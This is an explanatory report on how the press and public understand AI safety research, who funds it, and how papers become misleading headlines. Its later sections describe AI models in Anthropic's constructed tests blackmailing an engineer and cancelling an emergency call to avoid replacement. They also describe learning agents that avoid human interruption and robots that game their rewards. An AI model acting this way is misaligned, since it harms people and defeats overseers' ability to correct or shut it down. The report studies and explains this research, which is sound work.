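# How the public and the press understand AI safety research, and how company funding affects trust in it

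## What AI safety research is, who pays for it and how it reaches the public

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The harms range from accidents with products already in use to loss of control over far more capable systems. Researchers at AI companies, universities, non-profit laboratories and government institutes do the work, and the companies whose products are being studied pay for much of it. Most people never read the papers and learn about the results from news reports, often from a headline and a sentence or two.

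### What the field covers

*What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, sorts the field's concerns into accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Some of the work is about products that people use now. According to the institute's summary, Stanford researchers found that AI therapy chatbots may be less effective than human therapists and could also contribute to stigma and give dangerous responses.

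Other work concerns future strong AI (more often called artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. One problem is how a person can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a proposed solution called debate, in which an AI system answers a question and then defends its answer against challenges from another system, usually a copy of itself. Even if the human judge can't check the answer directly, they may still be able to tell whether the defence succeeded. Researchers can test such methods on existing models by picking a subject where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, and asking the expert to grade the outcome. They hope that a method that works there will also work where no expert exists.

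Researchers disagree about whether both kinds of work belong to one field. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they do, because they count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety research. They concede that many researchers and organisations use the name only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalises work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes philosophical and policy work. Some researchers who worry mainly about human extinction think the broad label obscures what they do, and prefer "AI existential safety". The definition affects who counts as an expert when governments ask for advice.

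Policy documents are similarly ambiguous about what safety means. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, where safety covers harms such as discrimination, with California's bill SB 1047, which dealt with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for different communities to work together without agreeing on what it means. This makes public opinion hard to measure, because when two people tell a pollster that they support AI safety research, one may be thinking of therapy chatbots and the other of human extinction.

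### Agendas, tests, policies and laws

News reports often merge four things that differ in whether they can bind a developer.

A research agenda is a list of open problems that researchers propose to study. It is not binding, even on the researchers who wrote it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with helping to set the field's early technical agenda. That year, parts of the press reported Google papers, including this one, as safety rules or a kill switch.

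A test result describes what a model did under particular conditions. It may embarrass a company, but no one has to act on it unless a policy or a law requires them to. The therapy chatbot study, for example, does not by itself oblige anyone to withdraw a chatbot.

A voluntary policy is a company's promise about its own conduct. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research by AI must be a plausible cause. The threshold is specific enough for outsiders to argue about whether the company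 has met it. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought it already had. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently" meet the threshold, and declared that it had done so in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026. But Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it has met it. It can also rewrite the policy, and the version Cotra read had been in effect only since July.

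A law binds developers whether or not they agree to it, and it can apply to AI without mentioning it. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over claims that the chatbot harms minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general took their consumer-protection approach from a case against Meta. Not every official-looking document is binding. The two American texts that Wang compares never bound developers, because the Blueprint was advisory and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The European Union's AI Act is binding and forbids some uses of AI outright.

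A company that misdescribes its voluntary policy to investors or customers may be liable under securities or consumer law, but it remains free to change the policy.

### Who pays

AI companies employ safety researchers directly. Anthropic lists teams that study the risks of AI models, how language models work internally, what the newest models mean for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and how people use AI in the real world. Figures for the size of such efforts are scarce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, by the company's own analysis, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, includes the company's caveat that safety research usually needs far less computing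 power than training a frontier model, so the percentage is a poor guide to total effort. The figure also covers only one company for about a week.

Companies also give outsiders money and access to models. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children, announcing the commitment in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies like OpenAI are in a unique position to do work that requires frontier models and a great deal of computing power. That is true, and it gives the companies leverage, because outsiders need a company's consent to study its unreleased models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot scheme under which the company began to admit a few outside evaluators in November 2026.

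The largest philanthropic donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented the debate method.

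The table's sums for Coefficient Giving come from the donor itself. The sums for the other donors are rough estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, based on public information.

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Large donors whom it advises |
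| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own funds; it also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google |

The sum of these rows would not give the total cost of AI safety research, because some money passes through two donors and would count twice, and because definitions differ. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, probably because it counts a somewhat different set of grants. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $40 million in 2019 from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. That overview counts only work on risks from advanced AI, so it would exclude a study of therapy chatbots.

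Governments also fund safety research, sometimes jointly with companies. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making advanced AI act as its developers intend. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million and announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and British, Canadian and Australian public bodies.

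Universities contribute mainly salaries and time, and their researchers apply to the funders above for the rest. There is no equivalent breakdown for safety here, but *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers AI research as a whole. It found that large technology companies funded about 10% of papers at leading AI conferences up to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies were the main supporters. The study counted the funding acknowledged in papers, not authors' employers, so it can miss papers that company employees write as part of their jobs.

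With so many payers, conflicts of interest are common. A person or organisation has a conflict of interest when they judge a question and stand to gain from one answer, whether or not their judgement is biased. An Anthropic employee who assesses the safety of an Anthropic model has one. The OpenAI Foundation also has one when it pays for research that could hurt OpenAI's business, because the foundation's wealth depends on the company's value.

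The usual remedy is to tell readers who paid for a study and what ties its authors have. This doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it lets readers take it into account. For a project with Alignment Project money, full disclosure would mean listing more than a dozen backers, and few readers would know how to interpret the list. Readers might learn more by asking what the sponsor controls. OpenAI says that its money does not influence how the Alignment Project selects projects. Research teams funded by its grant for research on children keep control of their conclusions and may publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

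### From paper to headline

A finding usually appears first in a paper or in a system card, the report a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. The company then summarises the finding in a blog post. Reporters write from the post, an editor adds a headline, and readers share the headline on social media.

A company can remove material from a report before it is published. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and its redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know about these redactions only because METR had kept the right to disclose them.

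When a company publishes research in a blog post, it chooses which number to emphasize. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the analysis behind the 6% figure, but the most widely repeated number from it was that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research and development. IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew roughly 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. "Leads" is the grade just below full autonomy, and means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Campbell (2026) covered the post for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The headline is more careful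 than many, because it credits the figure to Anthropic and keeps the quotation marks around "leads", but it doesn't mention that Anthropic's own model did the grading.

Headlines can also mislead readers about who is paying whom. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, the British technology site UKTN ran the headline *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* (2026). The government had announced money for research grants that the Institute distributes. Someone who saw only the headline could conclude that two AI companies were financing the state body that examines AI models, which would be a far more serious conflict of interest. The line beneath the headline mentions the Alignment Project, but people often see a headline without the text below it.

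Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its production software in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* stayed close to that claim. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put a higher figure in the headline, but the article kept Anthropic's warning that an eightfold rise in output almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. A later version on social media changed the subject from code to engineers, claiming that 80% of the company's engineers had moved to AI agents. The State of AI, a website that examined the change, suggests it was made because a general audience finds statistics about output boring but is frightened by statistics about jobs.

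Reporters can also add information that a company's announcement leaves out. OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside researchers "employee level" access to check the safety of its models. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) compared that promise with the pilot scheme the company announced, found the scheme much more restrictive, and put the researchers' doubts in the headline.

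Authors tend to put the funding statement at the end of a paper, where a reporter in a hurry may not look. As a result, the public may never learn who funded the research, even when the paper fully discloses it.

### Asking about trust and measuring it

One way to study whether a sponsor's name affects trust is to ask people directly, with a survey question such as "Would you trust a safety study less if an AI company had paid for it?" The answers give a stated effect, which is what people report or predict about their own reactions.

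Researchers can also run an experiment. Suppose they show everyone the same summary of a safety study, except that the last line names either an AI company or a public research council as the funder, chosen at random for each participant. Participants then rate the study's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. If the average rating is 4.2 among those who saw the company's name and 4.8 among the others, the measured effect of naming the company instead of the council is 4.2 − 4.8 = −0.6. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in age, politics and prior opinion of AI, apart from sampling error, so the funder's name is the only systematic difference between them.

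Surveys and experiments can disagree for several reasons. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, and some give the answer that sounds prudent. The survey question also draws attention to the funder, which a reader skimming the news may never notice. A company's name can lower trust by suggesting a motive to mislead, but it can also raise trust by suggesting first-hand knowledge of the models. A survey respondent may think only of the motive, while a participant in an experiment responds to whatever the name brings to mind.

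Surveys are still the natural way to learn whether people want companies to disclose funding, or who they think should do the research. Experiments also have limits. Participants read one short text, usually more carefully than they would on a phone, and the result may not carry over to other texts or countries. Experiments can measure a drop in trust, but not whether the company distorted the research. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. A company's name may reduce trust in a study more when compared with a public research council than with no named funder, because readers who see no name may already assume that a company paid.

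## Google's 2016 research papers, reported as safety rules and a kill switch

In June 2016, the press reported on two AI safety papers within about three weeks of each other. Google employees wrote both with researchers from outside the company. The first contains proofs about what a learning machine does after people interrupt it, and headlines described it as a Google "kill switch". The second lists open research problems, which one headline called "5 safety rules".

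### What an interruption can teach a robot

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents* in 2016. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. It gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in boxes from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot receives no reward.

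If we ignore the walk to the door, a trip outside is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average. That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors and neglect the more important job, though nobody meant to teach it this. It can learn this from the averages alone, without fearing a shutdown or knowing what one is. The worry is that a more capable machine could learn to disable the button in the same way. Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's records would probably not help, because the robot would then learn only from dry days, which are also a skewed sample.

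Orseau and Armstrong first change how an interruption is recorded. In their framework, the operator's signal temporarily replaces the robot's own way of choosing actions, so "go back inside" is recorded as an action the robot took rather than as something that happened to it. Whether this removes the distortion depends on how the program learns from its record.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

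Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The "max" means that the algorithm uses the value of the best action a′ available in the new situation. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the same formula but with the value of the action the robot actually takes next.

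Suppose that later rewards count in full (γ = 1) and the job ends after one box. Once outside, the robot can carry a box in for a reward of 1 or return empty-handed for 0, and the operator forces it to return half the time. Q-learning values going outside at max(1, 0) = 1, more than the 0.6 for staying inside, so the robot keeps choosing the outdoor job when nobody interferes. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, including the forced ones, and gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, so the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing Sarsa's update. When the operator has forced an action, the update instead uses one drawn from the robot's own policy, which it might have taken if left alone. That action is almost always carrying the box, so the estimate rises back to about 1.

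Their proof that ordinary Sarsa fails uses an even smaller world, with two situations and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent that always takes the best action earns 1 per step, for a total value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it stays in the first situation instead, it earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. But if the operator interrupts it at least half the time in the second situation, the better route is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that counts the interruptions therefore learns to stay in the first situation and never again enters the second, where people can interrupt it.

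The proofs also require that the agent sometimes ignore the button, because if every interruption succeeded, it might never explore enough to find the best behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong let the probability of ignoring it shrink towards zero. In one schedule that they show to be sufficient, the agent obeys with probability 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times it has been in that situation and c is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. With c = 1, the agent obeys 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable early on but slows exploration. Occasional failures are tolerable in a training procedure, but few people would accept them in an emergency stop.

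Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has a way to interrupt the agent and that the designer has specified the right reward. They then show that some algorithms will, in the long run, learn to act as if no further interruption were coming. This result is narrower than control over a dangerous machine. They leave open whether it can hold for all algorithms, and name methods that search directly for a good policy as an unsettled case.

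*Safely Interruptible Agents* does mention the concern that a "superintelligent" agent might resist shutdown. It responds with a proof about an ideal agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Even this agent, which no computer could run, can be safely interruptible in the weaker sense that its average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit with which Armstrong was also affiliated, announced the work on 1 June in *New paper* (2016) as a new approach to "corrigibility". This is MIRI's term for whether an AI system will let people correct it, a question that matters a great deal to researchers who worry about strong AI.

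### Five open problems and a cleaning robot

Three weeks later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published the research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real-world AI system badly. In such an accident, a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it did harm that the designer did not expect. This definition excludes deliberate misuse of AI. It also excludes privacy and discrimination, which the paper lists as related topics for others to study. The paper illustrates most of its argument with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

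Two of the five problems arise when the designer has written down the wrong goal. One is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might damage. A penalty for any change to the room would remove the need for such a list, but the robot would then also resist changes made by the people who work there. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not safe for a robot that is holding something heavy.

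Reward hacking, the other problem of wrong goals, means meeting a goal as written while defeating its purpose. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. If a designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain.

In the third problem, scalable oversight, the designer knows what good work looks like, but checking it often isn't practical. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask everyone in the building about every object. Amodei and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether a program that is shown its reward in only 10% of its practice runs can learn nearly as fast as one that is always shown it.

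The last two problems concern learning itself. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a robot try new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Designers of robot helicopters can program in an escape manoeuvre for when the ground gets too close, but this works only if they know in advance what can go wrong, and the designers of a program that runs a power grid may not know. Robustness to distributional shift is about coping with a change of environment. Methods that work on a factory floor may do damage in an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet may try to wash one with soap. Some of the researchers had seen a similar problem in real speech recognition systems, which did badly on noisy recordings and gave wrong answers with high confidence.

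"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ends its discussion of each of the five problems with suggested experiments, many of them in toy environments or video games. Designers could not have followed the list as a set of rules, because for most of the problems the authors did not know what a designer should do.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* took a middle position in a dispute at the time over whether discussions of AI should go beyond short-term issues. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, introduced an interview with Amodei by recalling that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI kept insisting that the talks should cover only short-term issues. The paper mentions superintelligent machines and then sets them aside: "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". Yet the same paragraph predicts that the problems will become "increasingly important"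 as AI grows more capable and takes on more of society's work. Olah (2016) called them "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June.

### How problems became rules and a theorem became a switch

PhoneArena's headline, *Google announces 5 safety rules for its artificial intelligence development*, is the plainest case of a problem being turned into a rule. The article below it calls the same five items "long-term research questions" and copies them from Olah's post for Google with their question marks (and one slip, "Reward Thinking" for "Reward Hacking"). Only people who read past the headline could have worked out that "How can we avoid gaming of the reward function?" is not a rule. PhoneArena gives its source as Google Research by way of the technology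 site CNET, so either site may have introduced the word "rules", which isn't in Olah's post.

PC Magazine (2016) made a similar change in the body of its August article, reporting that Google was calling for "an initial set of guidelines designed to govern AI" and describing the problems as five goals that designers "must keep in mind". "Avoid negative side effects" sounds like an instruction, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents avoiding them as a research problem and discusses several methods and the flaws in each.

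PhoneArena also wrote that the questions were "not unlike The Three Laws of Robotics", the fictional code in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbids robots to harm people. EAI's *Google is putting extra thought into AI safety concerns*, an article from a European innovation network, was more careful, conceding that the comparison would be a stretch before adding that the two "have a lot in common". But it also promised "sure-fire ways" of avoiding nightmare scenarios, which the paper does not offer. The comparison has some basis, because Amodei and colleagues cite a proposal, then more than twenty years old, to turn Asimov's first law into mathematics. However, they cite it as earlier work on safety and do not propose laws of their own.

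Journalists mistook the theorem in the interruption paper for a device. IBTimes UK's *Google working on emergency killswitch for rouge [sic] AI systems* described a "fail-safe" that would let a person shut down a machine that had learnt to ignore commands. The article quotes the warehouse example at length and nearly word for word, so readers could see what the paper was really about. But it then says that Google and Oxford would also "try" to stop machines from learning to avoid interruption, although the paper proves that this can be done for certain algorithms. TechCentral.ie's *Google DeepMind's kill switch research may ease AI fears* (2016) likewise said DeepMind was working on "what will be a kill switch".

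The researchers supplied some of the drama by using the phrase "big red button" in the paper's abstract. A reporter who read no further could reasonably think the paper was about building one. A BBC article, reproduced in Rico's blog post *Killing AI* (2016), opens with a "kill switch" but also quotes Orseau as saying "No system is ever going to be foolproof". In the same article, Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, welcomed the research and stressed the ability to switch a system off instantly. Sharkey also warned that a learning system can always find shortcuts that cut out the operator, which is closer to the paper's subject.

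A news story of the usual length could report the research accurately. The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016), which carries a Business Insider interview, also has an alarming title, but it reports that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, that Sarsa needs a modification, and that the researchers did not know whether every algorithm could be made safely interruptible. Its only claim about use in real systems is that DeepMind's founders would probably look to incorporate some of the findings.

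Many reports also credited joint work to Google. Half of each paper's authors worked for Google, one of two on the first paper and three of six on the second. The second paper's other authors were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. PC Magazine wrote that Google had released "its own early research". Crowe (2016), in *Google’s Top 5 AI Safety Concerns*, named the partners but then attributed the problems to what "Google thinks". The error is understandable because the news came from Google's blog, but Olah's post names all four institutions in its first paragraph.

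Even supporters of the agenda gave incomplete credit for it. Krakovna (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, titled a post *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. The title names only the Google team to which three of the paper's authors belonged. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a grant from the institute had supported another author, Paul Christiano, and Krakovna had given feedback. The post mentions neither fact. University press offices, by contrast, have an incentive to emphasise the university's role, and Pickles put Oxford first in the title *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*.

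Leaving out the partners matters because readers use the sponsor's name to judge whose interests might be involved. Newsweek introduced the off switch as an idea from Google DeepMind's researchers shortly after recalling Elon Musk's hints that Google was the one AI company to worry about. TechCentral.ie said that people afraid of robotic overlords would be "heartened" by Google's research. Whether suspicious or reassured, readers would have been judging only Google, without knowing how much of the work came from people it did not employ.

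The last error is to report accidents in machine learning as a story about strong AI. The clearest example is TechRadar's *Don't panic*, which said Google's switch would let people "turn off super intelligent systems no matter how big their egos get". The article also said the work was part of the DeepMind system that had recently won at the board game Go. The paper does not mention that system, and most of its results concern programs far simpler than a superintelligence. The NZ Herald was more measured, telling readers that researchers were not about to create a "doomsday AI" and that the worry was what happens when "robots with boring jobs go rogue".

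### Did the reports make the agenda a rulebook for strong AI?

Despite these errors, the coverage only partly supports the conclusion that the press presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a set of rules for strong AI in general. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) called the five items problems, named the partners and reported that the problems were minor for the moment. Reports on the paper therefore differed considerably in how they described it.

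| Report | What it called the five items | What kind of AI it had in view |
|---|---|---|
| PhoneArena | Rules in the headline, questions in the text | Consumer products such as Google Home and Amazon Echo, and smarter vehicles |
| PC Magazine | Goals for designers, alongside guidelines to "govern AI" | Robots that work around people |
| EAI | Problems | Machine-learning systems that have accidents |
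| eWeek | Problems | Smarter machines of the future |
| Crowe | Concerns and problems | AI in more general use, with an office robot as the example |
| Krakovna | Problems in a research agenda | Learning systems, from cleaning robots to higher-stakes uses |

The two reports that made the agenda sound binding were about fairly ordinary machines, while eWeek, which looked furthest ahead, described the agenda as research. PC Magazine came closest to the combined error of reporting binding rules for advanced AI, because it wrote "govern AI" without stating a limit, but its examples are about a robot that cleans a house. These six articles can't show how common each reading was across the press.

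The strong-AI reading appeared mainly in coverage of the other paper, on interruptions, whose text gave it some support. The two papers reached the same readers within a month, both under Google's name. PC Magazine linked them explicitly, explaining that the new project was about how to avoid ever needing the kill switch. eWeek, which had covered the research agenda carefully, wrote that Google's work with Oxford aimed to ensure that "hyper-intelligent" systems "will never be capable of actively blocking interruption by a human operator". A reader who followed both stories could easily conclude that Google was building a kill switch for superintelligent machines and had a rulebook to go with it, though no single article said so.

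It is also fair to read the agenda itself as partly about strong AI. Amodei and colleagues expected their approach to be useful against "potential risks, both short- and long-term", and wanted an approach to safety that would stay relevant as autonomous systems became more powerful. Krakovna, who knew the field well, thought the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety, and wrote of the need to "develop safety guidelines" for reinforcement learning. PC Magazine's word "guidelines" was therefore close to the language of insiders, although Krakovna meant guidelines that researchers had yet to work out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later applied the same list of problems to far more capable systems than researchers could test in 2016.

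But a problem can be relevant to strong AI without being specific to it. One reader, who had just finished several books on existential risk, took the paper to be about "AI safety in current times" in a 2021 note also titled *Concrete problems in AI safety*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticized the agenda from the perspective of present-day systems. It matched three of the problems with real-world cases and found that the existing frameworks missed important aspects of how things go wrong in practice. On balance, the reporters who said the problems would grow with AI were right, but others were wrong to treat the list as authoritative for every kind of AI.

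### What some readers made of it

Online comments show how some readers reacted to the stories. They can't show how widespread a belief is, as a survey of public knowledge could, because commenters chose to post and many were joking. Commenters also responded to a headline more often than to a paper. Neither paper gave them a vivid incident to argue over, like the 2025 test in which an AI model in a fictional office resorted to blackmail, so they drew on films and novels instead.

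The technology forum Slashdot ran the interruption paper under the heading *Google Is Developing an AI Kill Switch*. In one of the better-rated replies, a commenter told Google that the device already exists: "It's called the breaker box." This answers the headline but not the paper, which assumes that people can stop the machine and is about what it learns when they do. Others objected that an AI with internet access could copy itself elsewhere before anyone cut the power. Several brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. When someone said that Asimov had foreseen all this, others replied that his stories are largely about how the Three Laws fail. One reader complained that everyone, including the other commenters, was confusing AI with artificial consciousness, and said that ordinary programs built for specific tasks should be easy to stop.

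Even readers who understood the research agenda correctly soon began discussing strong AI. The forum thread *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* reproduced Google's announcement in full, with no mention of rules or switches. The first commenter was pleased that the robot's failures were "not like from the Terminator movie", because people might then discuss them more seriously. The next topic was whether anyone could keep a superintelligence locked inside a computer.

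## The 2025 blackmail test and its headlines

In May 2025, Anthropic gave reporters a vivid incident, which the 2016 papers had not done. The system card for its new model, Claude Opus 4, described a constructed test, an experiment that places an AI model in an invented situation to see whether it will misbehave. The model read that another system was about to replace it, and threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. In June, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. Press reports often conflated the two, although the tests used different instructions and produced different rates of blackmail.

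### The test in the system card

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails to read. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), Anthropic told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

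Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, though the system card doesn't give that figure. The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. According to Anthropic, when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

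The 84% therefore measures how often the model chose blackmail over giving in when researchers had left it no other option, not how often Claude would blackmail a real employer. Anthropic wrote that such behaviour was difficult to elicit and did not seem to affect what the model did in more ordinary circumstances. The company did not consider its concerns about the model a "major new risk".

### The study of 16 models

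In the June study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic had each model play "Alex", an AI agent that handled email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, without a person approving each one. In the main version, Anthropic instructed Alex in the system prompt to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a global outlook, that an executive named Kyle Johnson would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared that outlook, and that Johnson was having an affair.

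The researchers also used the emails to rule out the alternatives. Colleagues had apparently tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive and the rest of the board were temporarily unreachable, and Johnson's likely successors shared his views. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, then used the same prompts on other companies' models. They ran each model through each version 100 times.

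In another version, the researchers kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. Alex received no special goal, and in the emails, the new system had the same priorities. The table gives the blackmail rates for ten of the 16 models.

| Model | Conflicting goals and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
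| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column more closely matches the May test, and Claude Opus 4's 86% in that column is close to the 84% in the system card. The better-known 96% comes from the version with conflicting goals. Some models blackmailed when threatened only with replacement, while GPT-4.1 did so only when it also had a goal to defend. No model blackmailed when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Llama 4 Maverick reached 12% after a small addition to the main prompt.

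A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In another scenario, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", Johnson is trapped in an overheated server room and the model can cancel the call to emergency services. Seven of the ten models tested on it cancelled the call in more than half of their runs.

Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in any company's deployed models, and that its research "in no way suggested" that models blackmail people spontaneously. It thought the exact scenarios were unlikely, but expected the risk to grow as companies gave agents more autonomy. It advised requiring human approval for irreversible actions and being careful about giving a model both sensitive information and the power to act unmonitored.

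### How far people had to read

Most reports explained that the situation was invented, but some did so late. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* doesn't mention the fictional company until its ninth paragraph or the model's restricted choice until its thirteenth. The headline also misstates the condition, because the researchers did more than tell the model it would be removed. The article is otherwise careful, and quotes Anthropic's description of such behaviour as "rare and difficult to elicit". That description is compatible with a rate of 84%, because the rate applies only in a situation that hardly ever arises.

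Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) does not mention the restricted choice. It calls the emails fictional but describes them as about the model's "creators", so a reader could think the engineer the model threatened was a real Anthropic employee.

The business magazine Fortune (2025) called the test fictional in the summary above its first news story and described the company as pretend in the second paragraph. A few days later, the magazine's newsletter *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) explained both the fictional company and the forced dilemma in its sixth paragraph. Fortune's report on the June study, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), mentioned the restricted options in its summary and quoted Anthropic's main caveat at length.

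| Report | Test | Invented situation | Restricted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, first news story | May | Summary and paragraph 2 | Later in the text |
| BBC | May | Paragraph 9 | Paragraph 13 |
| Axios | May | Paragraph 7, for the emails only | Not mentioned |
| Goldman | May | Paragraph 6 | Paragraph 6 |
| Nolan | June, with a recap of May | "Simulated" in paragraph 2, the fictional company in paragraph 9 | Summary and paragraph 6 |

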